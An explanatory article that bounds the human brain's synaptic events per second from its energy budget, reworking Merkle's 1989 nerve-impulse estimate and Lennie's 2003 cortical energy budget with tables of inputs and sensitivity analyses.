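# Bounding the brain's synaptic events per second from its energy budget

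## What the calculation says and the facts about neurons it needs

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nerve impulses use part of that power, and each impulse sets off further processes that use energy at every synapse it reaches. The energy bound on synaptic events is the available power divided by the energy one event uses. It is the largest number of events the brain can sustain each second, roughly 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole human brain.

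Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used a division of this kind to estimate the brain's computing power. In neuroscience, Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used one to estimate how many neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can be active at the same time, and found that energy keeps the number very small.

### The formula and the identity

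A spike, or action potential, is the brief all-or-nothing voltage pulse that a neuron (nerve cell) sends down its output fibre. A synapse is a junction where that fibre meets another cell. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The bound is then:

synaptic events per second ≤ power available ÷ energy per synaptic event

The energy on the right is an average. One spike travels along a branching fibre and reaches thousands of synapses, so the energy per event is the total energy used by the spike, including its effects at the synapses, divided by the number of synapses it reaches.

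A second relation has nothing to do with energy:

synaptic events per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

The firing rate is the number of spikes a neuron sends per second, in hertz (Hz). This relation is true by definition if the average is taken over synapses, counting each synapse at the firing rate of the neuron that feeds it. If neurons that fire more often have more synapses, this average is somewhat higher than a plain average over neurons. Rough calculations treat the two as equal.

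Together the two relations cap the firing rate:

average firing rate ≤ power available ÷ (energy per event × number of synapses)

The third form matters because researchers can check it by recording with electrodes how often neurons fire, whereas nobody can count the synaptic events in a whole brain. The cap applies only to the average firing rate. Carlsmith (2020) notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that single neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second. The energy budget permits this as long as enough other neurons fire rarely.

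### One spike from start to finish

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and one axon, a long output fibre whose branches end at synapses on other cells. The neuron's membrane keeps the inside about 60 millivolts negative relative to the outside, a voltage called the resting potential. This voltage depends on unequal concentrations of ions (charged atoms), with more sodium outside the cell and more potassium inside.

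Ions leak across the membrane all the time, so even a silent neuron uses energy to move them back. The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the membrane, moves most of them. In each cycle it expels three sodium ions, takes in two potassium ions and uses up one molecule of ATP (adenosine triphosphate), which cells use as fuel. A mole of ATP yields about 50 kilojoules, or 8.3 × 10^-20 joules per molecule.

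A spike begins when incoming signals raise the membrane voltage to a threshold. Channels in the membrane then open and sodium rushes in, making the inside of the cell briefly positive. Potassium then flows out and the voltage falls back. The pulse moves down the axon by opening the channels in the next stretch of membrane.

A spike runs on concentration differences that the pumps have already built up. The neuron uses ATP afterwards, when the pumps expel the sodium that entered, so the energy per spike can be calculated by counting ions. *Neural Energy Supply-Consumption Properties Based on Hodgkin-Huxley Model* does this with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard mathematical description of the currents in a spiking membrane. In that simulation, about 8.9 × 10^12 sodium ions enter through each square centimetre of membrane during one spike. The pumps expel three ions per ATP molecule,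 so removing them takes about 3.0 × 10^12 ATP molecules, or 2.5 × 10^-7 joules, per square centimetre. The energy per spike therefore grows with the area of membrane the spike crosses, and Lennie's average human cortical neuron has about 10 centimetres of axon within the cortex alone.

When the spike reaches the end of an axon branch, it opens another set of channels, which let in calcium. The calcium can cause vesicles, which are small sacs of a signalling chemical (the neurotransmitter), to merge with the membrane and empty into the narrow gap between the two cells. The transmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. At an excitatory synapse, where the usual transmitter is glutamate, the receptors let in sodium, which moves the receiving cell slightly closer to its own threshold. The effects of many synapses add up, and if they reach the threshold, the receiving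 cell fires a spike.

Each of these steps has its own energy cost. Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, list the main ones at an excitatory synapse:

- in the axon, pumping ions back after the spike
- in the axon's ending, removing calcium, refilling vesicles and recycling their membrane
- in the receiving neuron, expelling the ions that came in through the receptors
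- in astrocytes, the support cells around the synapse, taking up used glutamate and converting it for return to the neuron

Inhibitory synapses, which make the receiving cell less likely to fire, mostly pass chloride. The usual account is that they use much less energy than excitatory synapses, because chloride is already close to balance at the resting potential.

According to *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, about half of signalling energy goes on ions that enter the receiving cell through receptors, 22 percent on spikes and 20 percent on resting potentials, assuming an average of 4 spikes per second. The first detailed budget, according to the review *Synapses*, assigned 47 percent to spikes and 34 percent to currents in the receiving cell. Its figure for spikes was higher because it was extrapolated from the squid giant axon, and mammalian axons were later found to let in less sodium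 per spike.

Many spikes that arrive at a synapse release no transmitter. The chance that a spike does is called the release probability. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* puts it at about 20 percent, while Lennie assumed 50 percent. Synaptic events, as defined above, include the arrivals that release no transmitter. An event in which transmitter is released and the receiving cell responds is a successful transmission. Failures use little energy because no ions enter the receiving cell, so the average energy per event depends heavily on how common failures are.

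### How many neurons, how many synapses, how much power

The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides them into about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, 69 billion in the cerebellum (a dense structure at the back of the brain) and fewer than 1 billion elsewhere. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the total to a study of only four male brains, which supports no more than an average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study by the same method, on five female brains, implies 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges do not overlap, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

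This hardly matters for the energy bound, because the number of neurons does not appear in any of the three relations. The number of synapses does appear, and it is even less certain. Carlsmith gives a common range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in all. The best counts are for the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, where the 2025 report cites 164 trillion, give or take 17 percent. Estimates based on synapse density are higher. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre, and at that density Lennie's cortical volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres would hold about 3 × 10^14. So the count is uncertain by a factor of about two even in the best-studied part of the brain.

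Power is the most certain of the three quantities. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy. According to *The restless brain*, a mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 percent of the resting level. The same budget therefore applies whether a person is resting or doing arithmetic.

The familiar 20 watts, however, is the rate at which the brain uses energy from glucose. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, distinguish this from the energy supplied as ATP, which neurons run on, because some of the energy in glucose turns to heat while cells make ATP. Lennie cites a young adult brain as using 77 milligrams of glucose per minute, which releases about 20 watts. At his yield of 30 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose, and 50 kilojoules per mole of ATP, the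 same glucose supplies a little under 11 watts of ATP energy. Round numbers of 20 watts for glucose and 10 watts for ATP are good enough for a first calculation.

### A rough division

Take 10 watts of ATP energy and 10^-14 joules per synaptic event, which is about 120,000 ATP molecules. A watt is a joule per second, so:

10 joules per second ÷ 10^-14 joules per event = 10^15 events per second

If the brain has 10^15 synapses, each can receive at most one spike per second on average. If it has 10^14, the limit is ten per second. The figure of 10^-14 joules is supported by Lennie's figure for the energy a whole spike uses, which comes to 1.1 × 10^-14 joules when divided among the synapses the spike reaches.

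Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, reports similar figures from the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who calculated the energy used by spikes and synaptic transmissions separately. In his calculation, 10^11 spikes per second at 10^-10 joules each use 10 watts, and 10^15 transmissions per second at 10^-14 joules each use another 10 watts. Dividing the spikes' energy among the transmissions doubles the energy per transmission to 2 × 10^-14 joules, so his full 20 watts still supports 10^15 transmissions per second. The 10 watts of ATP energy alone would support half as many.

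In *Data-Driven Neuromorphic DRAM-based CNN and RNN Accelerators* (2020), Delbruck and Liu, who design computer chips modelled on the nervous system, did this calculation in reverse. They multiplied an unknown firing rate by the energy per synaptic activation, the synapses per neuron and the number of neurons, set the product equal to 10 watts, and solved for the rate, getting about one spike per second. Their energy per synaptic update was about 10^-13 joules, ten times the figure above, so their version implies 10^14 events per second. Most of the difference between 10^14 and 10^15 comes from the energy assumed per event. Delbruck and Liu warn that their inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

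All these calculations start from the energy that events in the brain use, as calculated from measurements on real neurons. Physics sets a much looser limit through Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. For a budget of 20 watts, Carlsmith gives a limit of about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second, *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) gives 6.7 × 10^21, and Sandberg, who used a lower energy per bit, gives 1.6 × 10^22. This limit holds for any machine that erases bits at that temperature, and it is millions of times higher than the synaptic bound because a synaptic event uses millions of times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

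### A ceiling and an estimate

The figure of 10^15 is a strict ceiling because it assumes that all the brain's ATP goes towards synaptic events. Cells also use ATP to maintain resting potentials, build proteins and move material along their fibres. Subtracting the energy that goes to uses other than synaptic events gives a lower, energy-based estimate, which is meant to be close to the real rate.

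The gap between the ceiling and the estimate can be large. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* puts signalling at nearly 75 percent of the energy used by grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's synapses, but that share includes the energy used to maintain resting potentials. Lennie found that the human cortex uses about 13 percent of its energy to pump back the ions moved by spikes and their synaptic effects. If the same share held for the whole brain, the ceiling of 10^15 synaptic events per second would fall to an estimate of about 1.3 × 10^14.

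An estimate should use the most likely value of each input, but a ceiling should use the highest plausible power and the lowest plausible energy per event. If the energy per event is set too high, the real brain could exceed the "ceiling". The 10^-14 joules used above is a typical value, not a minimum. If the true average were a third of that, the ceiling would be 3 × 10^15 events per second. Lennie's best estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, but he got 0.94 when he set the main inputs to values that lower the energy per spike or raise the energy available. Neither is a strict ceiling, since both leave energy for other things.

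The bound also covers only synaptic events. It leaves out signals that neurons send through direct electrical junctions or through chemicals that diffuse over wide areas, and any processing by support cells, though these all draw on the same power supply.

### Why forecasters of AI wanted the number

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made some of the best-known early forecasts of artificial intelligence by comparing the growth of computer hardware with an estimate of the brain's computing power and asking when machines would catch up. Merkle had the same question in mind. Carlsmith wrote his study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on it to estimate how much computation it would take to train such systems. Carlsmith says explicitly that enough hardware does not by itself produce a capable machine, because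 someone still has to create the software.

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that thinking machines were far off because a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg calculated that this much power implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the average efficiency of computers then in use, which is more than most published estimates for the brain. He also rejected Krauss's conclusion, because the brain shows that a mind can run on 20 watts, and a machine that works differently might need far less computation for the same task.

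Many of the published estimates multiply synapses by firing rate and then by FLOPs (additions or multiplications on a computer) per event. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOP per second as one "brain-equivalent" and reports a range in the literature from 10^15 to 10^17. Carlsmith found that estimates built this way differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, and that many assume rates around 100 spikes per second. At that rate, 10^15 synapses would produce 10^17 events per second, which would use 1,000 watts at 10^-14 joules per event.

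## Choosing the event to count: Merkle's 1989 estimate from nerve impulses

Merkle considered two quantities that the brain's energy budget could bound. One was the number of synapse operations per second, which are close to the synaptic events defined above. The other was the total distance that all the brain's nerve impulses travel in a second. The idea of measuring distance came from computer engineering, where moving signals between logic gates becomes a major limit as the gates get faster and smaller. Textbook values are enough to work out how much energy a nerve impulse uses per millimetre of axon.

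Merkle was at Xerox PARC, a computer research laboratory in California, when he posted the article to a nanotechnology newsgroup in June 1989, shortly before it appeared in print. The article gives three estimates of the brain's computing power. The simplest multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate to get 10^16 operations per second.

Another estimate starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Most of its output cells, called ganglion cells, compare the light at the centre of a small patch with the light around it. Merkle assumed that each comparison takes about 100 analog additions and happens about 100 times a second, so each ganglion cell's output requires 10,000 additions per second. About a million axons leave the eye, which makes 10^10 additions per second for the whole retina. He then scaled this up by the number of nerve cells. The retina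 has about 10^8 and his textbook gave the brain between 10^10 and 10^12, so his estimate for the brain was 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second. With 86 billion neurons, the same scaling gives about 9 × 10^12. This scaling assumes that an average neuron in the brain does as much computation as an average cell in the retina, and Merkle gave no evidence for that.

### From one millimetre of axon to 2 × 10^15 jumps

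The remaining estimate is based on energy. Support cells wrap many long axons in layers of myelin, a fatty insulation. About every millimetre, the myelin has a gap, called a node of Ranvier, where the axon's membrane is exposed. Sodium enters at these nodes, and the impulse in effect jumps from one to the next.

A membrane with opposite charges on its two sides is a capacitor. Its capacitance C, in farads, is the charge it holds per volt, and the energy it stores at voltage V is ½CV². Merkle treated one node and the insulated stretch beside it as a single capacitor that every passing impulse discharges:

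1. Membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, which is 10^-14 farads per square micrometre. A node with 30 square micrometres of membrane therefore has 3 × 10^-13 farads.
2. The insulated stretch is about 1,000 micrometres long, 500 times the length of a 2-micrometre node. Myelin makes its capacitance per unit area about 250 times lower, so the whole stretch has twice the capacitance of the node, or 6 × 10^-13 farads.
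3. The two together have 9 × 10^-13 farads.
4. The voltage acting on sodium is 0.11 volts. The resting potential supplies 60 millivolts of this, and the higher concentration of sodium outside adds the equivalent of another 50.
5. The energy is ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11², or about 5 × 10^-15 joules.

Merkle took a textbook figure of 25 watts for the brain's power and rounded it down to 10, because a significant part of the brain's energy is not used for useful computing. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump gives at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Each jump covers a millimetre, so the brain's impulses could travel a combined two billion kilometres every second.

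He then argued that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimetre, so 2 × 10^15 was also the limit on synapse operations. His final range for the brain was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. The bottom reflects the retina and the top reflects the synapse count, so the range mixes analog additions with synapse operations. Merkle was aware of this, and was not surprised that the brain performs fewer additions, since an addition seemed to him the more powerful operation.

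Thomas Donaldson discussed the article on a cryonics mailing list and thought that a close look might shift the figure by as much as a factor of ten. He called that trivial and asked what the number signified. Merkle answered in *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989) that it showed computer hardware would soon outperform the brain by a very large margin. A factor of ten may well be trivial for a forecast on that scale, but it matters for an energy bound, where it separates 10^14 from 10^15.

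### Checking the energy of a jump

Merkle's figure of 10 watts is about right, although for a different reason from the one he gave: the brain has about 10 watts available as ATP. A strict ceiling would have used the full 25 watts, which allows 5 × 10^15 jumps per second.

Merkle's energy per jump is too low because ½CV² gives only the energy that sodium ions lose as they flow in, and the neuron uses more than that to pump them out. The charge that enters is capacitance times voltage, about 10^-13 coulombs, or about 620,000 sodium ions. At three ions per ATP molecule, removing them takes about 2 × 10^5 molecules, or 1.7 × 10^-14 joules, roughly three times Merkle's figure. A factor of two arises because the pump moves every ion against the full 0.11 volts, whereas the voltage driving the ions in falls towards zero as they enter and so averages half that. The rest of the difference is energy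 used to bring potassium back in and energy lost as heat. At 1.7 × 10^-14 joules per jump, 10 watts supports about 6 × 10^14 jumps per second.

Even this is a minimum, because potassium channels begin to open before all the sodium channels have closed. The two flows partly cancel, so extra sodium has to enter to produce the same change in voltage. In mammalian axons the extra is about 30 percent.

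Ion counts in other cells support the correction. *Energy demands of diverse spiking cells from the neocortex, hippocampus, and thalamus* gives 12 to 38 nanojoules per square centimetre of membrane for one spike, depending on cell type. Merkle's formula gives 6 nanojoules, which is below that range, while counting ions at 0.11 volts gives 19. The Hodgkin-Huxley simulation described earlier gave 250 nanojoules. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to the squid giant axon, where the sodium and potassium flows overlap much more than in these cells, which probably explains much of the difference.

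Merkle also chose what he called a relatively small node, so that any error would overstate the brain's capacity. A node 2 micrometres long with 30 square micrometres of membrane belongs to an axon nearly 5 micrometres across, which is large for the brain. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* cites a median of 0.6 to 1 micrometre in the white matter of the human cortex, which contains its long-distance fibres. Thinner axons have smaller nodes, but they also have thinner myelin, and myelin keeps capacitance down. In the rat optic nerve, myelinated axons average about 0.8 micrometres across and have a node every quarter of a millimetre. Their capacitance is about 2 × 10^-12 farads per millimetre, more than twice Merkle's value. His value therefore does err towards overstating the brain's capacity, as he intended, but not because the node is small.

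He was also right that fibres without myelin use more energy. *The node of Ranvier in CNS pathology* explains that myelin lowers the capacitance, so less sodium has to enter to change the voltage and the axon needs less ATP to pump it out. (The cells that form the sheath use some energy to maintain their resting potential.) It is less clear how much energy myelin saves. In *The metabolic efficiency of myelinated vs unmyelinated axons*, Neishabouri and Faisal (2011) simulated a myelinated human peripheral axon 1 micrometre across and found that a spike used 0.05 picomoles of ATP per square centimetre of membrane, compared with the 0.53 picomoles they cite for an unmyelinated fibre in the hippocampus. They report a seventyfold saving per unit length, but for axons of equal diameter those two figures imply a saving of about tenfold. Seventy is the ratio of ATP use at the node, 3.5 picomoles,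 to the average along the same fibre. Lennie cites a simulation of a cortical neuron in which myelin saved only 24 percent.

### Synapses in a chain and synapses along an axon

The step from jumps to synapses contains a more serious mistake. Neuroscience textbooks did not usually give the average distance between synapses, so Merkle inferred it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays a signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. A hundred synapses over 100 millimetres gives an average distance of one millimetre.

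This is the distance a signal travels between one crossing from neuron to neuron and the next. The energy bound depends instead on the spacing of synapses along an axon, because a spike runs down every branch of the axon and reaches all the synapses on it. In Lennie's figures for the human cortex, the average neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and makes 17,500 synapses. If a signal passes through a chain of 100 such neurons, Merkle would count 100 events, one for each synapse the signal crosses, and 100 millimetres of travel. But the 100 spikes that carry the signal travel along 10 metres of axon in total and cause 1.75 million synaptic events.

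Lennie's figures of 4,000 metres of axon and 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre of cortex imply one synapse every 5.7 micrometres of axon, 175 times closer together than Merkle assumed. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons and synapses in a cubic millimeter of cortex* lists the same two values for the mouse, from the anatomists Braitenberg and Schüz, so the figures for human cortex depend partly on mouse anatomy. Lennie argues that this is justified because the number of synapses per unit volume is much the same across species, but he accepts that axon dimensions are less certain in the thicker human cortex.

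A newer map of mouse cortex supports a spacing of this size. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports 4 kilometres of axon and more than 524 million synapses in about a cubic millimetre of tissue, or one synapse every 7.6 micrometres. The count of 164 trillion synapses for the human neocortex, mentioned earlier, is about half what Lennie's density implies, so the spacing becomes about 12 micrometres if the length of axon stays the same. That is still more than 80 times as many synapses along the axon as one per millimetre.

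### The same sum for a cortical axon

Correcting the spacing alone would raise the limit from 2 × 10^15 to about 3.5 × 10^17 synaptic events per second. That figure would still be wrong, because it applies the energy of a myelinated fibre to synapses that mostly sit on thin branches without myelin. These branches have an average diameter of only 0.3 micrometres, according to BioNumbers, but a millimetre of one has about ten times the capacitance of a millimetre of Merkle's myelinated fibre.

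For the 5.7 micrometres of branch between one synapse and the next, the sum is:

- membrane area: π × 0.3 × 5.7 ≈ 5.4 square micrometres
- capacitance: 5.4 × 10^-14 farads
- stored energy: ½ × 5.4 × 10^-14 × 0.11² ≈ 3.3 × 10^-16 joules

Ten watts would then allow about 3 × 10^16 synaptic events per second. Counting ions and ATP instead of stored energy raises the energy per event to 1.0 × 10^-15 joules, about 12,000 ATP molecules, and lowers the limit to 10^16 events per second.

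These are valid upper limits, but they rule out very little. Spread over 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 3 × 10^16 events per second would permit average firing rates of 30 to 300 spikes per second. The limits are this loose because they count only the energy needed to charge the axon. In Lennie's budget, the axon accounts for 33 percent of a spike's energy, currents in the receiving cells for 52 percent, and releasing and recycling transmitter for about 9 percent. Per synapse reached, the last two use about 81,000 ATP molecules, nearly seven times the 12,000 needed to charge the axon.

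Lennie's own figure for the axon is higher than 12,000, at about 45,000 ATP molecules per synapse. He scaled it up from Attwell and Laughlin's squid-based budget for rodents, *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), which assumed that four times the minimum amount of sodium enters. With the smaller excess found in mammals, synapses would account for an even larger share of the energy.

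At 10 watts, the different choices give these limits:

| Energy included in one event | Joules per event | Events per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm of myelinated axon, stored energy (Merkle) | 5 × 10^-15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 1 mm of myelinated axon, ATP for pumping | 1.7 × 10^-14 | 6 × 10^14 |
| 5.7 µm of thin unmyelinated axon, stored energy | 3.3 × 10^-16 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 5.7 µm of thin unmyelinated axon, ATP for pumping | 1.0 × 10^-15 | 1 × 10^16 |
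| Whole spike, synapses included, divided by 17,500 (Lennie) | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 9 × 10^14 |

Merkle's limit is only a little over twice the one from Lennie's full spike, but the agreement is mostly luck. He made the energy per event 175 times too high by assigning a whole millimetre of axon to each synapse, and about 370 times too low by using a kind of fibre that needs less energy, counting stored energy instead of ATP, and leaving out the synapses. These errors nearly cancel, so his method isn't supported by the fact that his answer looks reasonable today.

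### Which events are worth counting

Distance can still be a sensible unit for questions about communication. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that compares the brain with computer hardware, starts from the total length of the brain's axons and dendrites and an average data rate of 10 bits per second. But converting distance into synaptic events requires the number of synapses per millimetre, which varies across the brain. The thin branches in the cortex have about 175 per millimetre, while the myelinated axons of the white matter, which makes up about half of the human brain, have almost none.

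A useful event must be countable, have a known total energy, and matter to computation. Sodium ions crossing the membrane meet the first two conditions. Pumping one out takes a third of an ATP molecule, so 10 watts is enough to pump out about 3.6 × 10^20 per second. But this count doesn't measure how much processing the brain does, because an axon with more membrane moves more ions to deliver the same spike. Analog additions are close to what people mean by computation, but nobody knows how to count them across a whole brain or how much energy one takes.

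Spikes are a better choice. Electrodes can record them, and at Lennie's figure of 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike, about 2 × 10^-10 joules, a 10-watt brain could produce at most 5 × 10^10 spikes per second if all its neurons were like the cortical neurons in his estimate. But a spike from a neuron with a hundred synapses counts the same as one from a neuron with ten thousand, although the second can affect far more cells.

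The synaptic event avoids this, because it is when one neuron can influence another, and researchers can at least sample the synapse counts and firing rates that determine the number of events. Its energy use is harder to establish than that of a length of axon, because processes that follow the spike's arrival use most of the energy.

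## A complete calculation for the human cortex: Lennie's 2003 energy budget

Lennie estimates the energy each spike uses, including the processes that follow its arrival, and the total energy the cortex has available for spikes. Dividing the total by the energy per spike gives the number of spikes the cortex can sustain. He turned to energy because an electrode can show that one neuron responds strongly during a task, but not how many others respond at the same time. His inputs are mostly published averages, so a reader can repeat the calculation and change any of them.

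### The energy available for spikes

Brain scans of resting people show that the cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. Lennie assumed a cortex with a surface of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, which weighs about 475 grams and contains 1.9 × 10^10 neurons. The energy left for spikes follows in five steps:

1. Each molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP, so a gram of cortex makes 12 micromoles of ATP per minute.
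2. A cortex of 475 grams makes 5,700 micromoles, or 3.4 × 10^21 molecules per minute. At 50 kilojoules per mole this is about 4.75 watts.
3. The sodium-potassium pump uses about half, or 1.7 × 10^21 molecules per minute. This share comes from experiments in which researchers blocked the pump with ouabain or a similar drug and measured how far energy use fell.
4. Maintaining the resting potential takes 8.6 × 10^8 ATP molecules per second for a neuron and 3.1 × 10^8 for an astrocyte. The cortex has almost as many support cells as neurons, and together they need 1.3 × 10^21 molecules per minute.
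5. Subtracting this from the pump's share leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute to pump back the ions moved by spikes and their synaptic effects.

The half of the ATP that the pump does not use goes mainly to transport along axons and dendrites, chemical signalling inside cells and general upkeep.

The remainder in the last step is between 11 and 12 percent of the cortex's ATP, slightly less than the 13 percent in Lennie's chart. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a summary written for research on AI timelines, gives 23 percent, but that is the share of the pump's energy, not the cortex's.

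### The energy of one spike

For the energy of a spike, Lennie scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's rodent budget. He assumed that a human synapse works like a rat synapse, and that human axons and dendrites are 2.5 times as long but no thicker. With 7 × 10^8 synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, the average neuron makes 17,500 synapses. He assumed that half of the arriving spikes fail to release transmitter, so one spike causes 8,750 releases. The ATP goes to:

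- currents in the receiving neurons: 1.2 × 10^9 molecules, or about 140,000 per release
- carrying the spike through the axon, cell body and dendrites: 9.2 × 10^8 molecules
- releasing and recycling transmitter: 2.1 × 10^8 molecules, or about 23,000 per release

The unrounded entries add up to 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike. Pumping ions accounts for 2.2 × 10^9 of them.

### The firing rate and the number of events

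The pump can use 3.9 × 10^20 ATP molecules per minute for spikes, or 6.5 × 10^18 per second. Dividing by 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules per spike gives 3.0 × 10^9 spikes per second in the whole cortex. Dividing again by 1.9 × 10^10 neurons shows that the average neuron can fire 0.16 times per second, or about once every six seconds.

For a single neuron, the same calculation starts with its share of the cortex's supply, 3.0 × 10^9 ATP molecules per second. Half of this, 1.5 × 10^9, goes to the pump. Maintaining the resting potentials of the neuron and its share of the support cells uses about 1.15 × 10^9 of the pump's portion, which leaves 3.5 × 10^8 per second. A spike needs more than six times the amount left over each second.

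Lennie gave the energy of a spike as 2.4 × 10^9 but divided by 2.2 × 10^9, which AI Impacts took for a small error. The lower figure is correct here because the supply being divided includes only the pump's ATP, and the energy per spike should likewise include only pumping.

Each spike reaches 17,500 synapses, so 3.0 × 10^9 spikes per second produce about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per second in the cortex. At a 50 percent failure rate, about 2.6 × 10^13 of these are successful transmissions.

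This is an energy-based estimate. A strict ceiling comes from assuming that all 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute go to spikes, at the full 2.4 × 10^9 molecules per spike. Neurons would then average 1.25 spikes per second, and the cortex would have about 4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. AI Impacts compared this ceiling with Lennie's rate to argue that the rate is too low by at most a factor of eight, even if the allowance for other processes is badly wrong.

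### How errors in the inputs change the result

Lennie published an error analysis with the paper, in which he changed one input at a time:

| Input | Value used | Changed to | Spikes per second per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump's share of ATP | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Pump's share of ATP | 50% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Glucose use (µmol per gram per minute) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Failure rate at synapses | 50% | 20% | 0.12 |
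| Failure rate at synapses | 50% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Thickness of axons and dendrites | as in rodents | 25% greater | 0.26 |
| Density of neurons | 40,000 per mm³ | 20,000 per mm³ | 0.23 |
| Axons within the cortex | no myelin | all myelinated | 0.18 |

Lennie concluded that no single uncertainty has a large effect. That is true in absolute terms, because every rate in the table is well below one spike per second, but some of the relative effects are very large. For example, lowering the pump share from 50 to 40 percent cuts the rate to about an eighth, and both values are within the published range.

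The result is this sensitive because the energy for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. With Lennie's other inputs held fixed, the calculation reduces to:

average firing rate ≈ 1.37 × (pump's share of ATP) − 0.525

The 0.525 represents the resting potentials, which need the same energy whatever the pump's share. If that share were 38 percent, or if resting potentials took 30 percent more energy than Lennie assumed, nothing would remain for spikes. He considered the energy for resting potentials one of his less certain inputs. A membrane with lower electrical resistance leaks more ions, and most experiments have found a lower resistance than the one he used, so an error here would probably make his rate too high.

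Small changes in the supply matter for the same reason. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives a yield of 30 to 32 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose. Using 32 instead of 30 increases the supply by 7 percent but raises the firing rate by more than a quarter, to about 0.20 spikes per second.

Two other estimates of the supply show how far the answer can move:

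- *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) uses 3.09 watts of ATP for the grey matter and 1.63 × 10^10 cortical neurons. If the pump gets half of this and each cell's resting potential needs what Lennie assumed, resting potentials use the pump's entire share and the neurons cannot fire at all.
- Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, averaged glucose use per cortical neuron across rodents and primates. Her average predicts 240 micromoles per minute for 16 billion human cortical neurons, or about 6 watts of ATP. With the same pump share and the same energy per cell and per spike, the rate is about 0.5.

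Doubling the energy supply would thus take the cortex from silence to three times the firing rate Lennie calculated. Cortical neurons do fire, so 3.09 watts and his other inputs cannot all be right, but we can't tell from the calculation which are wrong.

Errors in the energy of a spike matter less, because the calculation only divides the remaining energy by this number. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the sodium that enters during a spike at only about 25 percent above the theoretical minimum, compared with four times the minimum in the rodent budget. Applying the newer value to the axon, cell body and dendrites lowers Lennie's figure for the current by more than two thirds, although he had thought his figure for the axon was already at the low end of the usual range. The average firing rate rises only to about 0.23 spikes per second, since the currents in the receiving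 neurons stay the same.

Changing the synapse count affects the number of synaptic events per second less than it affects the firing rate. The lower count of 164 trillion synapses mentioned earlier would give Lennie's neurons about 8,600 each. Each spike would then use less energy, so the rate would rise to about 0.23 spikes per second, but each spike would reach fewer synapses. The total would fall from 5 × 10^13 to about 3.7 × 10^13 events per second. The 2026 paper cites at least 30,000 synapses on a pyramidal cell (the main type of excitatory neuron) in the upper layers of human cortex. If that were the average for all neurons, the rate would fall to about 0.11 spikes per second and the total would rise to 6.5 × 10^13 events per second.

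A higher failure rate raises the number of arrivals the cortex can sustain but lowers the number of successful transmissions. If 80 percent of arrivals fail, a spike uses less energy and the cortex can sustain 8 × 10^13 arrivals per second, but only 1.6 × 10^13 of them succeed. If 20 percent fail, it can sustain 4 × 10^13 arrivals per second, of which 3.2 × 10^13 succeed. An estimate of events per second is therefore ambiguous unless "events" is defined as either arrivals or successful transmissions.

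If densities stay the same, the size of the cortex does not affect the firing rate, because the energy supply, the energy used to maintain resting potentials and the number of neurons all grow in proportion to volume. The total number of synaptic events per second also grows with volume. One older study measured about twice Lennie's volume in a single brain, and a cortex of that size would have 10^14 events per second at the same 0.16 spikes per second.

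### All the favourable assumptions together

Lennie also changed several inputs at once, each in the direction that allows more spikes. He assumed that 75 percent of spikes arriving at a synapse fail to release transmitter, that a quarter of axons are myelinated, and that axons and dendrites are 25 percent thicker. He also raised glucose use to 0.50 micromoles per gram per minute and the pump's share of the energy to 60 percent. Together, these changes raised the average firing rate to 0.94 spikes per second.

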